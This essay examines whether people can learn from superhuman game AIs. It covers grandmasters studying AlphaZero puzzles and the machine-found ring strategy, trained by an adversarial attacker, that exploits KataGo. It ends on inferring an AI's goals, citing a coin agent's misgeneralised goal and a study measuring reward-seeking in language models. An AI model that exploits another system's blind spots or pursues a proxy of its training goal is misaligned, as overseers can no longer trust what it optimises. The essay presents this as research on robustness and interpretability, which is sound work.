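The players were in the top 0.004% of the international rankings, and all had held a world title. The paper doesn't name them, but *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, lists them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Their titles therefore include women's and blitz championships as well as the main world championship. Kramnik had worked with McGrath and colleagues on AlphaZero before the test, so at least one participant already knew its play well.

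Each puzzle was a prototype of one concept, and a grandmaster solved it by choosing AlphaZero's move.

1. In the first phase, the grandmaster tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
2. In the second, the grandmaster studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's main line and a few variations.
3. In the third, the grandmaster tried four new puzzles for each of the same concepts.

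Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random, so neither set should have been systematically easier. The final puzzles were new, so a player could not solve them just by remembering AlphaZero's moves from the second phase. The researchers never named the concepts or told the players which puzzles belonged together. Chess coaches also teach with sets of puzzles on a theme, but here the players had to discover the themes themselves. The researchers chose this method because a written explanation of a concept might have been wrong.

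Each grandmaster got different concepts, because the researchers couldn't tell in advance which ones people could learn and wanted to try as many as possible. So nobody can tell whether a player who improved a lot was a good learner or had easy concepts.

### Checking the results

The table shows the published scores, along with the gains that follow from them in percentage points.

| Grandmaster | First phase | Third phase | Published gain | Gain from the scores |
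|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0/12 | 5/12 | 42 | 42 |
| 2 | 4/12 | 7/12 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 3/12 | 5/12 | 16 | 17 |
| 4 | 6/16 | 7/15 | 6 | 9 |
| All | 13/52 | 24/51 | not given | 22 |

The published gain for the fourth grandmaster doesn't match the scores. It would be correct for a score of 7 out of 16, so the researchers may have counted a missing puzzle as unsolved. The discrepancy makes little difference to the overall result, a rise from 25% to 47%.

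The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which indicates how much the average could easily vary by chance. The average is correct, since the players solved 11 more puzzles across the 13 concepts, but the standard error is too small to be consistent with the other figures.

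A standard error of 0.12 seems too small for these results. Scores change by whole puzzles, and for five of the 13 concepts they stayed the same or fell. With that standard error, the gains would have a standard deviation of only 0.12 × √13, or about 0.43 puzzles, and most would be close to 0.85 puzzles.

The lowest possible standard error comes from the most even set of changes that fits the published totals. In that case, two concepts lose one puzzle each, three stay level, three gain one and five gain two. The squares of these changes add up to 25, so

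$$\text{SE}_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum d^2 - n\bar{d}^{\,2}}{n(n-1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{25 - 13 \times 0.846^2}{13 \times 12}} \approx 0.32$$

Here $d$ is the change for one concept, $\bar{d}$ is the average change and $n$ is the number of concepts. The true figure is therefore at least two and a half times the published one.

With a standard error of 0.12, the average gain would be seven standard errors above zero, which chance would almost never produce. With a standard error of 0.32, it would be 2.7 standard errors above zero, and chance would produce a change at least that large about 2% of the time. If the changes were less even, the standard error would be larger, and at about 0.39 the result would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level.

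Other ways of analysing the scores also give modest evidence of improvement. If the score on each concept were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur about 11% of the time. That test ignores the size of the changes. Treating each grandmaster as a single observation may be fairest, because one person's results on different concepts aren't independent. The average gain is then 23 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 45. The players probably improved, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

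These results are even weaker evidence of who learned most. The first grandmaster gained the most after scoring 0 out of 12 in the first phase, but that score may have been partly bad luck, and an unlucky player tends to do better next time. This could explain why some players gained more than others, but not the average gain, because the researchers didn't pick players for their low scores.

### Why AlphaZero played 9.Bg5

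In one first-phase puzzle, a grandmaster chose 9.Be3, which develops the bishop and helps control the center. AlphaZero instead plays 9.Bg5. If Black attacks the bishop with the pawn move h6, the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after 9.Be3, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

That difference matters in the following line.

| Move | White | Black | What happens |
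|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Bg5 | h6 | Black attacks the bishop with a pawn |
| 10 | Be3 | 0-0 | The bishop retreats, and Black castles |
| 11 | Nxd4 | exd4 | The players exchange knights |
| 12 | Qxd4 | Ng4 | White wins a pawn, but Black's knight moves aside so that the g7 bishop attacks the queen |
| 13 | hxg4 | Bxd4 | White takes the knight and lets Black take the queen |
| 14 | Bxd4 | | White takes the bishop |

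White has given up a queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, plus the pawn taken on move 12. Players sometimes sacrifice a queen to give checkmate or win back material within a few moves, but here White can do neither that quickly and continues developing pieces. Schut and colleagues still consider White better if Black's pawn is on h6, but losing if it is on h7.

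They explain that the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and the final position suggests how. Black no longer has the bishop that protected h6. White's bishop on d4 controls the diagonal leading to g7 and h8, and White's pawn has left the h-file. A white rook on that file could therefore capture the h6 pawn and threaten checkmate on h8, where the bishop would protect the rook. If Black's pawn were still on h7, the king could recapture a rook that took it.

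The bishop's detour can help even if the queen sacrifice never happens. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* gives the line 9.Be3 Nxf3+ 10.Qxf3 Nh5, after which Black gets a good position by playing f5. That move is less effective if Black's h-pawn is already on h6, probably because the h-pawn no longer protects g6.

Strong players already know that they can provoke a pawn move to create a weakness. They would find it harder to see that this particular weakness makes a queen sacrifice work four moves later. Provoking a weakness is a reason to consider 9.Bg5, but a player has to calculate to find out whether the move is good.

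### An idea that was "not natural"

Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. AlphaZero plays the quiet queen move 21.Qd2, and in one of its lines, White sacrifices a pawn on b4 five moves later. This removes one of the pawns in front of White's king on b1, but White gains space and opens the position while Black's pieces are badly placed. White later gives up a knight on d5 as well and ends up better.

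The grandmaster who missed both moves solved none of the four puzzles for this concept in the first phase and two of four in the third. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the player described 21.Qd2 as a useful move that stopped a black knight from reaching e4, protected the pawn on f4 and prepared b4. Schut and colleagues write that the player found the idea "useful" but "not natural", but in the full comment "useful" refers to the queen move and "not natural" to the later advance to b4. The player apparently understood the queen move easily after seeing AlphaZero's continuation.

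The grandmasters called various puzzles "clever", "very interesting" and "something new". One found a position very complicated and said it was "not easy to understand what to do". In another comment, a player called an idea "hard to spot" even after seeing the solution. These comments are good evidence that experts found the positions difficult and interesting, but weaker evidence of learning, because a player can admire a solution without being able to find the next one.

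It also isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common, and the researchers admit that readers may not see it. They describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often by improving the placement of one's pieces, but that describes a great deal of good chess. They also admit that their explanation may miss some of the concept's depth. A player could still recognise the pattern without being able to describe it, but then the test scores would be the only evidence that there was a pattern to learn.

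### Learning a concept or learning the test

The study had no control group, so any improvement could have come from getting used to the test rather than learning a concept. The researchers had chosen positions where a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero preferred a different move, so the solutions were often far from obvious. After studying a dozen or more of these positions, a grandmaster might have become more suspicious of natural-looking moves.

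A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a grandmaster narrows every puzzle down to a natural move and an odd one, and the odd one is always right. Choosing the odd move a quarter of the time gives a score of 25%. If the grandmaster starts choosing it half the time after seeing the solutions, the score rises to 50%, slightly more than the four grandmasters' combined 47%, without the grandmaster learning any of the concepts.

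Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have been primed to look for complex and counterintuitive moves, and say the size of this effect is unclear. They argue that priming should affect top players less than weaker ones because top players routinely look for such moves. That is plausible, but the grandmasters had missed 39 of the first 52 puzzles, which left plenty of room for a hint to help.

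When earlier versions of AlphaZero trained on a concept's prototypes, they also got better at random positions. Something similar may have happened with the grandmasters, but the third phase didn't test any of them on concepts they hadn't studied.

The scoring is also a problem because a player who finds a different but equally good move gets no credit, and a player can gain a point by moving toward AlphaZero's preferences. Those preferences may be partly accidental, like the replies that different training runs settled on in the Spanish opening. Schut and colleagues discarded pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equal, but they compared AlphaZero's line with an inferior one from its own search, which a grandmaster might not have chosen.

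Grandmasters may also have good reasons to play differently from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues point out that people can choose moves that exploit an opponent's limited strength, time or energy, while AlphaZero trained to play the best move. The grandmasters were told to find a correct move, so they had less reason to play this way than in a real game, but habits from competition may still have affected their choices.

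*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a different doubt, arguing that people often know an idea and see it in a position, but reject it because they miss one critical move in the variations. They may also find several good ideas and struggle to weigh them against each other. On this view, the grandmasters missed moves like 9.Bg5 because they can't calculate as well as AlphaZero, not because they lacked a concept.

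This is a convincing explanation for many of the first-phase mistakes. It would be even more convincing for less expert players, because *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that the lines engines recommend are often too hard for most players. But this explanation doesn't show why the grandmasters improved. Studying a few dozen lines would hardly make a world champion better at calculating, so the players must have changed something else, such as which moves they took seriously. They could have done this because they recognised a concept or had learned to distrust the natural move.

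Schut and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and, in the abstract on the Oxford group's website, as a "preliminary human study". But in the paper's introduction, they say that teaching the grandmasters validated the hypothesis that AlphaZero has superhuman knowledge that people can learn. The scores are consistent with that claim but too weak to support it, because the players may have learned only that the obvious answer was usually wrong.

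### What a decisive study would need

The simplest improvement would be to test every player on some concepts they had studied and some they had not. Learning a particular concept should raise the score for that concept more than the others, whereas a general distrust of natural moves should raise both scores equally. This would also control for differences in strength between players, because each player's scores would be compared with each other.

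The test should also include positions where the idea looks applicable but doesn't work. In the 9.Bg5 example, researchers could use two versions of the position just before the queen sacrifice, one with Black's pawn on h6 and one with it on h7. A player who understood the idea would sacrifice only with the pawn on h6, while a player who had only learned to prefer surprising moves would tend to sacrifice in both. To give partial credit for good alternatives, the researchers could score each move by its win-rate loss, as the Go studies did.

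The study would also have to be larger. Suppose players who had not studied a concept solved 36% of its new puzzles, and players who had studied it solved 47%. This would mean that half of the improvement in the original study came from general effects. The number of puzzles needed in each condition is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

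Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 0.36 and 0.47, $n$ is about 310, compared with the 51 puzzles in the original third phase. If each player solved 12 puzzles in each condition, the study would need about 26 players. This calculation treats all puzzles as independent, so the real number would probably be somewhat higher. There are more than enough grandmasters for a study of this size, though too few current and former world champions.

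Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment outside chess, described in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*. They recruited 1,155 people for a simple game in which players choose ten moves through a network, each worth between −50 and +400 points. People tend to avoid losses, but the best strategy accepts some early on to reach the most valuable links. A program found this strategy in less than five minutes of training.

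The researchers randomly assigned participants to 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, the first generation included three copies of the program. The other half had only people. Players in later generations chose someone from the previous generation to learn from, usually the highest scorer. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. Every network was new, so a player couldn't succeed by repeating a remembered sequence of moves.

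In Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment, only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the best strategy. In all 15 populations that began with machines, people learned the strategy from the machines, and in 9 of them people were still using it in the last generation. In each generation after the first, about 30% to 50% of the players in these populations also described the strategy in writing, compared with almost none in the human-only populations. This is evidence that many participants could explain the strategy as well as apply it.

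Their result doesn't carry over directly to AlphaZero's concepts, because a player can state the network strategy in one sentence and easily see its advantage in the scores. In an earlier experiment, *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, bots had only a limited influence on the solutions people passed on. The paper suggests that people might copy a program more often if it explained its reasoning. A concept that its discoverers can barely describe is likely to be harder to teach than either kind of solution.

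Schut and colleagues suggest making the second phase interactive. A grandmaster could then play 9.Be3 against AlphaZero and see what was wrong with it, instead of only reading lines the researchers had selected. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) argues more broadly for having language models teach people concepts that may be superhuman. Chess players can already check any move with an engine, so a useful study would compare studying puzzles chosen for a concept with doing the same amount of ordinary engine analysis.

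There is some evidence that such analysis helps when players have made mistakes. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) followed 3,000 Lichess players and found that they played more accurately against people after using AI to analyse their losses to bots, but not after analysing their wins. The grandmasters were also mostly studying puzzles they had got wrong. But the Lichess players chose which games to analyse, so they may have differed in motivation, and the study measured general accuracy, not the learning of a new concept.

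No larger study of AlphaZero's concepts with chess players seems to have followed. Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles, so others can check the solutions with a modern engine. They withheld AlphaZero's code and games because these are proprietary, and the grandmasters' individual answers for privacy. Without the answers, outsiders can't check whether the wrong ones were nearly as good as AlphaZero's, or recalculate the standard error from the changes for each concept.

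Researchers could get around the first restriction by using Leela Chess Zero, which is public. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the concept-finding method to Leela and includes code for creating the data and analysing the concepts. Another team could use this code to produce its own puzzles and run the test with ordinary grandmasters. The test would teach Leela's concepts instead of AlphaZero's, so a failure would not show that the original four grandmasters had learned nothing. A success with proper controls would be much better evidence that people can learn new chess concepts from inside a network.

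## How people learned a machine-found way to beat KataGo

AlphaZero's concepts are hard to put into words, and nobody has shown conclusively that grandmasters learned them. People learned much more easily a strategy that a program found in 2022 for beating KataGo. It takes a few sentences to describe, and a strong amateur used it without computer help to beat some of the best Go programs. It is almost useless against people, because an ordinary amateur can see the trap and avoid it.

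### Training a program against one opponent

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, here called the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself. It learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

A self-play program normally searches as if its opponent would choose moves the same way it does. The attacker instead took its opponent's replies from KataGo's policy network, so it could find moves that KataGo would answer badly, even if a sensible player would punish them. It could query that network about any position but couldn't see the network's weights.

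The attacker started from random weights and would have lost every game to KataGo at full strength, so the researchers first trained it against an early version of KataGo that did no search. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they switched to a later version or increased the amount of search KataGo did.

The first attacker exploited a loophole in the scoring by getting KataGo to pass while some of the attacker's stones still stood in KataGo's territory. Human players would agree that such stones were dead and remove them, but under the computer rules KataGo was using, the stones stayed on the board and KataGo didn't score the territory around them. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but failed when KataGo ran 32 or more simulations per move. The researchers blocked the trick with a hand-written rule about passing and trained a second attacker.

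Training the second attacker took as much computing as one graphics processor does in 2,223 days. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) estimated that KataGo's training used more computing than that, which lowers the share to 10%.

About 40% of the way through training, this attacker was winning by capturing large groups that had almost run out of adjacent empty points. This failed when KataGo used a moderate amount of search. From about halfway, the attacker mostly captured ring-shaped groups, and near the end of training it also began to beat KataGo when KataGo used search.

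### The ring

The strategy has four steps.

1. The attacker places a small group in an area where KataGo is strong. The group looks dead.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and KataGo's stones join up into a closed ring.
3. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside, often over more than a hundred moves.
4. The attacker fills the empty points next to the ring and captures it.

In the simplified position below, B marks KataGo's stones and W the attacker's.

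```
.  W  W  a  W  W  .
W  B  B  B  B  B  W
W  B  W  W  W  B  W
W  B  W  b  W  B  W
W  B  W  W  W  B  W
W  B  B  B  B  B  W
.  W  W  W  W  W  .
```

The ring of 16 black stones has one adjacent empty point left, at *a*. The eight white stones inside also have one left, at *b*. If White moves next, White plays *a* and captures the whole ring. If Black moves next, Black can play *b*, capture the eight stones and gain plenty of room inside. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur would make the right choice almost every time. KataGo often plays elsewhere until it is too late, and in real games its last chance to save the ring usually comes several moves before the capture.

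Wang and colleagues describe a typical game, in which KataGo played Black and ran 1,600 simulations per move. The attacker opened so badly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning rose above 90% before move 10. The attacker began building the inner group at move 20 and started to surround the ring at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time until move 189. In such games, its estimate typically stays above 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, often until one move before.

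KataGo's developer suggests that the network passes information from stone to stone around the ring but doesn't detect when that information has returned to where it started. It would then count the same empty points several times and rate the ring as very safe. Wang and colleagues tested positions in which changing one or two stones broke the ring but left the best moves and the safety of every group the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the positions before and after the change completely differently. So the closed loop causes the mistake, although this doesn't prove that the network counts points more than once.

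### How much search helped

The attacker ran 600 simulations per move in all of these games.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations per move, and running 10 million takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two win rates are rough estimates. With only 50 games played, the true win rate at 10 million simulations could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%.

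More search helps KataGo foresee the capture, but the attacker learned to set longer traps. Wang and colleagues sampled 25 of the attacker's wins at each of two search levels. KataGo lost the ring an average of 6.4 moves after its last chance to save the game when it ran 1,600 simulations, and 8.4 moves after when it ran 10 million. Part of this difference may arise because a deeper search detects the shorter traps, so the attacker wins only with the longer ones. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion simulations in each of five positions from games it had lost, and it still chose a losing move every time.

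The attacker plays Go badly. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. In more than 2,300 games on the online server KGS, it reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. A novice can therefore beat the attacker, which beats KataGo, which beats every professional in an even game. Ratings that give each player a single number, such as Elo, can't represent all three results.

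### Kellin Pelrine's wins

Kellin Pelrine, another member of the team, studied the attacker's games and then tried the strategy without a computer's help. The Financial Times described Pelrine as a player one level below the top amateur ranking. The results come from the paper and the *Human games* page on the project's website.

| Opponent | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a KataGo bot on KGS | Won 14 of 15 |
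| The same bot, with 3, 5 or 9 handicap stones | Won with each handicap |
| Leela Zero, 4,096 simulations | Won 6 of 9 |
| KataGo and Leela Zero, 100,000 simulations | Beat each program |

Pelrine did win 14 of 15 games, as widely reported, but all 15 were against one bot, a custom version of KataGo that was then the strongest available on KGS. In the game he lost, the ring capture still worked, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. The games at 100,000 simulations are weaker evidence of how reliable the method is, because neither source gives the number of attempts.

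The handicap games show how large the weakness was, because a professional given a nine-stone handicap would almost certainly beat any opponent, human or machine.

Pelrine had clearly learned more than a sequence of moves. The attacker trained only against KataGo, and it won 8 of 132 games when Wang and colleagues matched it with Leela Zero, while Pelrine won 6 of 9. The comparison isn't exact, because Leela Zero could search up to ten times as much against the attacker as against Pelrine. An experienced player commenting on the LessWrong post *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* offers a plausible explanation: the attacker had memorised particular ways of luring KataGo into a ring, which failed when Leela Zero played other moves, whereas Pelrine could adapt because the goal was clear.

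Other players have since used the strategy against KataGo, Leela Zero and three other strong programs. According to Mezha.Media, Pelrine said learning it is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult." The method still takes some skill at Go, because a player has to keep the outer stones safe and hold enough territory for the capture to decide the game.

### Attempts to train the weakness away

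KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks. It still won by capturing rings, in 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations and in 7 of 40 games at 100,000.

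Tseng and colleagues tested later networks from the same training program. They also tried a more intensive defence, alternating for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. New attackers beat both the later networks and the version of KataGo trained over those nine rounds.

| Defence | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 simulations | At 65,536 simulations |
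|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 65% | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |

The paper's introduction lists higher win rates, 92% and 90%, but not how much search KataGo used. The May 2024 network lost more often than the older one, but to a different attacker, so the extra training didn't necessarily make it weaker. Overall, the defences helped, since the undefended KataGo lost 97.3% of games at 4,096 simulations. They also made the nine-round version slightly weaker in ordinary play, where it lost 66% of games to the undefended KataGo.

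The new attackers changed the size and position of the ring or the shape of the group inside it. People find these rings much the same and equally easy to defend. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise the kinds of ring in its training games but had not learned a rule that covers all rings.

Pelrine also repeated several of the new attacks by hand. One took more than 20 attempts against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations. Another, which uses a larger, oblong ring, worked on the third attempt, at 4,096 simulations. The extra training therefore made some versions of the strategy much harder for a person to use, but a person could still use others.

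One new attacker won without using a ring. It set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit, in a line of play that depended on taking one back. KataGo couldn't recapture because that would have repeated an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, and one of the attacker's dead groups came back to life. The attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations but was much less effective against deeper search. Pelrine managed to use the attack only when KataGo had no real search.

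### Is the network's design to blame?

KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and can have difficulty processing a large ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program played at about the level of a top professional, but a new attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 simulations. Pelrine found it the easiest of the programs to beat with a ring.

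In one 11×11 position, the transformer program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning although Black was winning. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate fell to 1.7%. Convolution therefore can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself never faces an opponent who sees what it misses, but they accept that the problem could also lie in deep learning more generally.

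KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that the new networks analyse games significantly better at about the same speed. Nobody seems to have published a test of the ring strategy against them. The earlier transformer's losses are a reason to doubt that a transformer design alone solves the problem, but that program had not trained on ring positions, and one that had might do better.

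In ordinary play, KataGo was still much stronger than people in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo beat it in a match where he had a two-stone handicap advantage. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values that advantage at about 17 points. Shin won both of his games by less than that, so KataGo made up ground even when it lost, though it had only 20 seconds per move and Shin had five hours per game. Shin played to protect his lead. In the second game he chose a long corner sequence that left less of the board to fight over, and 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) describes the third as a contest for territory without wild fighting. Neither of these two articles mentions a ring.

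### Easy to learn, hard to find

The ring strategy was easier to learn than most of AlphaZero's concepts because it doesn't require a player to judge positions differently. Pelrine already knew how to surround and capture a group, and only had to learn that KataGo would fail to defend one of a particular shape. The result was also obvious, since a player either captures the ring or doesn't. A grandmaster studying 9.Bg5, by contrast, had to understand why a pawn on h6 mattered several moves later, and could play the move correctly without gaining a visible advantage.

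People who learned the strategy also learned more about an opponent than about Go, because the ring works only against programs that misjudge it. Players who copied the early 3-3 invasion could use it against anyone.

Yet experts had not found it in years of training with KataGo. Wang and colleagues believe that nobody exploited the weakness before their attacker did. They learned that programs misjudged rings only from their attacker's games, although someone else may have noticed an occasional mistake earlier.

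Rings are rare in normal play, so people had few chances to see KataGo misjudge one. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved*, another LessWrong post, estimates that rings had appeared in far fewer than a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's self-play games. The commenter infers this because adding rings at that rate quickly changed the network's predictions. Players also studied with KataGo mainly to find good moves, whereas the attacker had to play badly for a hundred moves or more before its strategy worked. No one trying to play well would have done that, but the attacker played more than a million games, according to Vice, and its training rewarded any move that led KataGo to lose.

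## What the game cases imply for reading a superhuman system's goals

Everyone who studied AlphaGo, AlphaZero or KataGo already knew the program's objective, because its developers had chosen and published it. Players only had to learn a strategy for pursuing it. People studying an unfamiliar AI system may not know its objective, and may hope to infer it from the system's behaviour or from inside its network. The game cases mostly test how well people can learn a strategy when they know the objective, which they can do without being any good at inferring an unknown one.

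Schut and colleagues draw a related distinction between the terminal goal that all of AlphaZero's plans share, which is the best possible result, and the instrumental goals of each plan, which depend on the position. An instrumental goal might be to capture a particular piece or control more of the board. Their concepts describe instrumental goals. A grandmaster who studied 9.Bg5 already knew that AlphaZero was trying to win, and learned something about how it does so.

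### Moves that looked slack

During its Go match with Lee Sedol, AlphaGo sometimes gave up points for no visible reason, especially when it was ahead. Commentators took some of these moves for mistakes because they had the wrong objective in mind. Chouard (2016), who covered the match for *Nature*, explained that AlphaGo was maximising its probability of reaching a winning position, whereas people tend to maximise territory.

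A simple model shows how the two can conflict. Suppose the final margin after a move follows a bell curve with average $m$ and standard deviation $s$, in points. The chance of winning is then

$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Move | Average margin | Standard deviation | Chance of winning |
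|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Solid | +3 | 2 | 93% |
| Ahead | Ambitious | +8 | 8 | 84% |
| Behind | Solid | −3 | 2 | 7% |
| Behind | Ambitious | −8 | 8 | 16% |

A program that maximises its chance of winning plays the solid move when it is ahead, although this gives up five points on average. When it is behind, it plays the ambitious move, although it will then usually lose by more. AlphaGo's play fits both halves of the table. After it fell behind in game four, it made moves that looked desperate, and a large loss was no worse for it than a narrow one.

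Error in a program's estimates may be enough to explain some slack moves. If the program gives one move a 99.2% chance of winning and another 99.1%, the difference is probably smaller than that error, so it might choose a move that gives up ten points without gaining any safety.

In a blog post written two days after the match, Irpan (2016) pointed out that AlphaGo chooses moves by its chance of winning, so points matter only as far as they help it win. Players were explaining these moves by saying that AlphaGo would prefer a 90% chance of winning by one point to an 80% chance of winning by ten. Irpan objected that AlphaGo compares only the 90% with the 80%, and the margins don't affect its choice.

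Irpan also wrote that AlphaGo doesn't know the margin exists. The results it trained on recorded only who won, but its network could still have represented the score, because the score helps to predict the winner. A researcher who found territory in the activations might have wrongly concluded that AlphaGo's objective was to gain territory. The same problem arises with any concept that probes find, because a program has to track many things that aren't part of its objective.

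People who judged AlphaGo by points also underestimated it. Andy Jackson of the American Go Association told Chouard that the odd moves may have misled Lee about the program's strength early in game one. A commentary published by the Future of Life Institute suggested that the boards looked balanced to people while Lee's chance of winning steadily fell. Professionals who thought a game had turned late may have misread the earlier positions.

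The final margins were misleading for the same reason. The British Go Association reported that AlphaGo finished game two only a few points ahead, though Lee never felt he was leading. In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in their first game by half a point, the smallest margin possible. Slashdot's *Google's AlphaGo AI Defeats the World's Best Human Go Player* relayed Hassabis's explanation that the program maximised its chance of winning, not its winning margin.

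DeepMind had published this objective about six weeks before the match, so nobody had to infer it from the moves. Silver and colleagues (2016) described self-play as adjusting the policy network toward "the correct goal of winning games". The slack moves made sense once people remembered this. The example therefore shows that knowing an objective helps people understand strange behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence that they could have recovered the objective from the behaviour alone.

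### An explanation that can excuse mistakes

People who know that a program only maximises its chance of winning can use this to explain away almost any odd move, including a real mistake. In game five, AlphaGo, playing White, made an exchange at moves 58 and 59 that let one of its own groups die. Fan reports in *Challenge Match*, a commentary on the game, that AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning barely changed. The dead stones also removed Black's best answer to White's next move, 60, and by move 68 the estimate had risen above 70%, up from 56% at move 26.

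Fan still calls the exchange foolish by human standards and thinks AlphaGo may have missed a chance to settle the game. A steady estimate can't show whether he is right, because it comes from the same program that chose the move. In game four, the value network's output was still about 70% when AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79, and it fell sharply only at move 87, according to WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016). For several moves, the program's estimates showed no more sign of a real mistake than they did of the sacrifice in game five.

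AlphaGo's win in game five doesn't settle whether move 58 was a mistake either. Its estimate of its winning chances rose to 84% by move 90 and 92% by move 144, but Lee had made a serious mistake of his own at move 79, when he played safe instead of extending into the center. Fan blames this mainly on Lee's feeling that he was ahead after the unexpected gain. AlphaGo could therefore have played a bad move at 58 and recovered because Lee misjudged the position.

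### Could players have worked out the objective?

A strong player who knew nothing about AlphaGo's training could probably have guessed its objective from a short list of candidates by studying positions where the candidate objectives favour different moves. Most positions would not have helped, because a program that maximises its chance of winning and one that maximises its margin of victory would usually play the same move.

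Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two objectives recommend different moves in only 5 of 100 positions. In those five, a program that maximises its chance of winning plays the safer move 80% of the time, and one that maximises its margin does so 30% of the time. If the program plays the safer move in four of the five, the odds in favor of the first objective increase by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right)^4 \times \frac{0.2}{0.7} \approx 14$$

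Only five of the 100 positions provide any evidence, though that evidence is fairly strong. KataGo, which gets a large reward for winning and a small one for points, would be harder to tell apart from AlphaGo. The difference would show mainly in games that were already decided, where KataGo would still be rewarded for extra points.

This kind of inference works only if the true objective is on the list of candidates and the observer can tell which move serves which objective. Either condition may fail when a person studies a superhuman system. In 2016, Go professionals often couldn't tell who was ahead, so they would have struggled to identify the safer move. Players can now use an engine to check, but only because someone built one with a known objective.

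Some candidate goals may also lead to the same behaviour in every situation people see. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a game agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through the level instead. Its behaviour in training looked correct. To measure reward-seeking in language models, they train two copies of a model on documents that imply opposite preferences in its grader, the process that scores its answers. They then measure how far each copy's behaviour follows the preference implied by its documents.

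The coin agent shows that a system can end up pursuing a goal that differs from its training objective. AlphaGo had less room for such a gap because its developers programmed its search to favor moves with a higher estimated chance of winning. The estimate could be wrong, as it was at move 79, but anyone who read the description of the search knew what it was selecting for. A network that outputs actions directly has no separate search to inspect.

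### Reasons for hope

Probes found human concepts in AlphaZero, which gives some hope for reading a superhuman system's goals. McGrath and colleagues point out that earlier evidence of human concepts in neural networks came from networks exposed to human-made data, such as text or labelled images. AlphaZero never saw a human game. If it learned concepts like king safety just because they are useful, other systems that learn largely on their own may also represent things people have words for. People might then be able to describe those systems' goals at least partly in those words.

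People may be able to learn ideas they don't yet have. Schut and colleagues describe human and machine knowledge as overlapping circles, and aim to enlarge the human one. The four grandmasters scored higher after studying AlphaZero's solutions, which is consistent with this, but getting used to the test could also explain the improvement.

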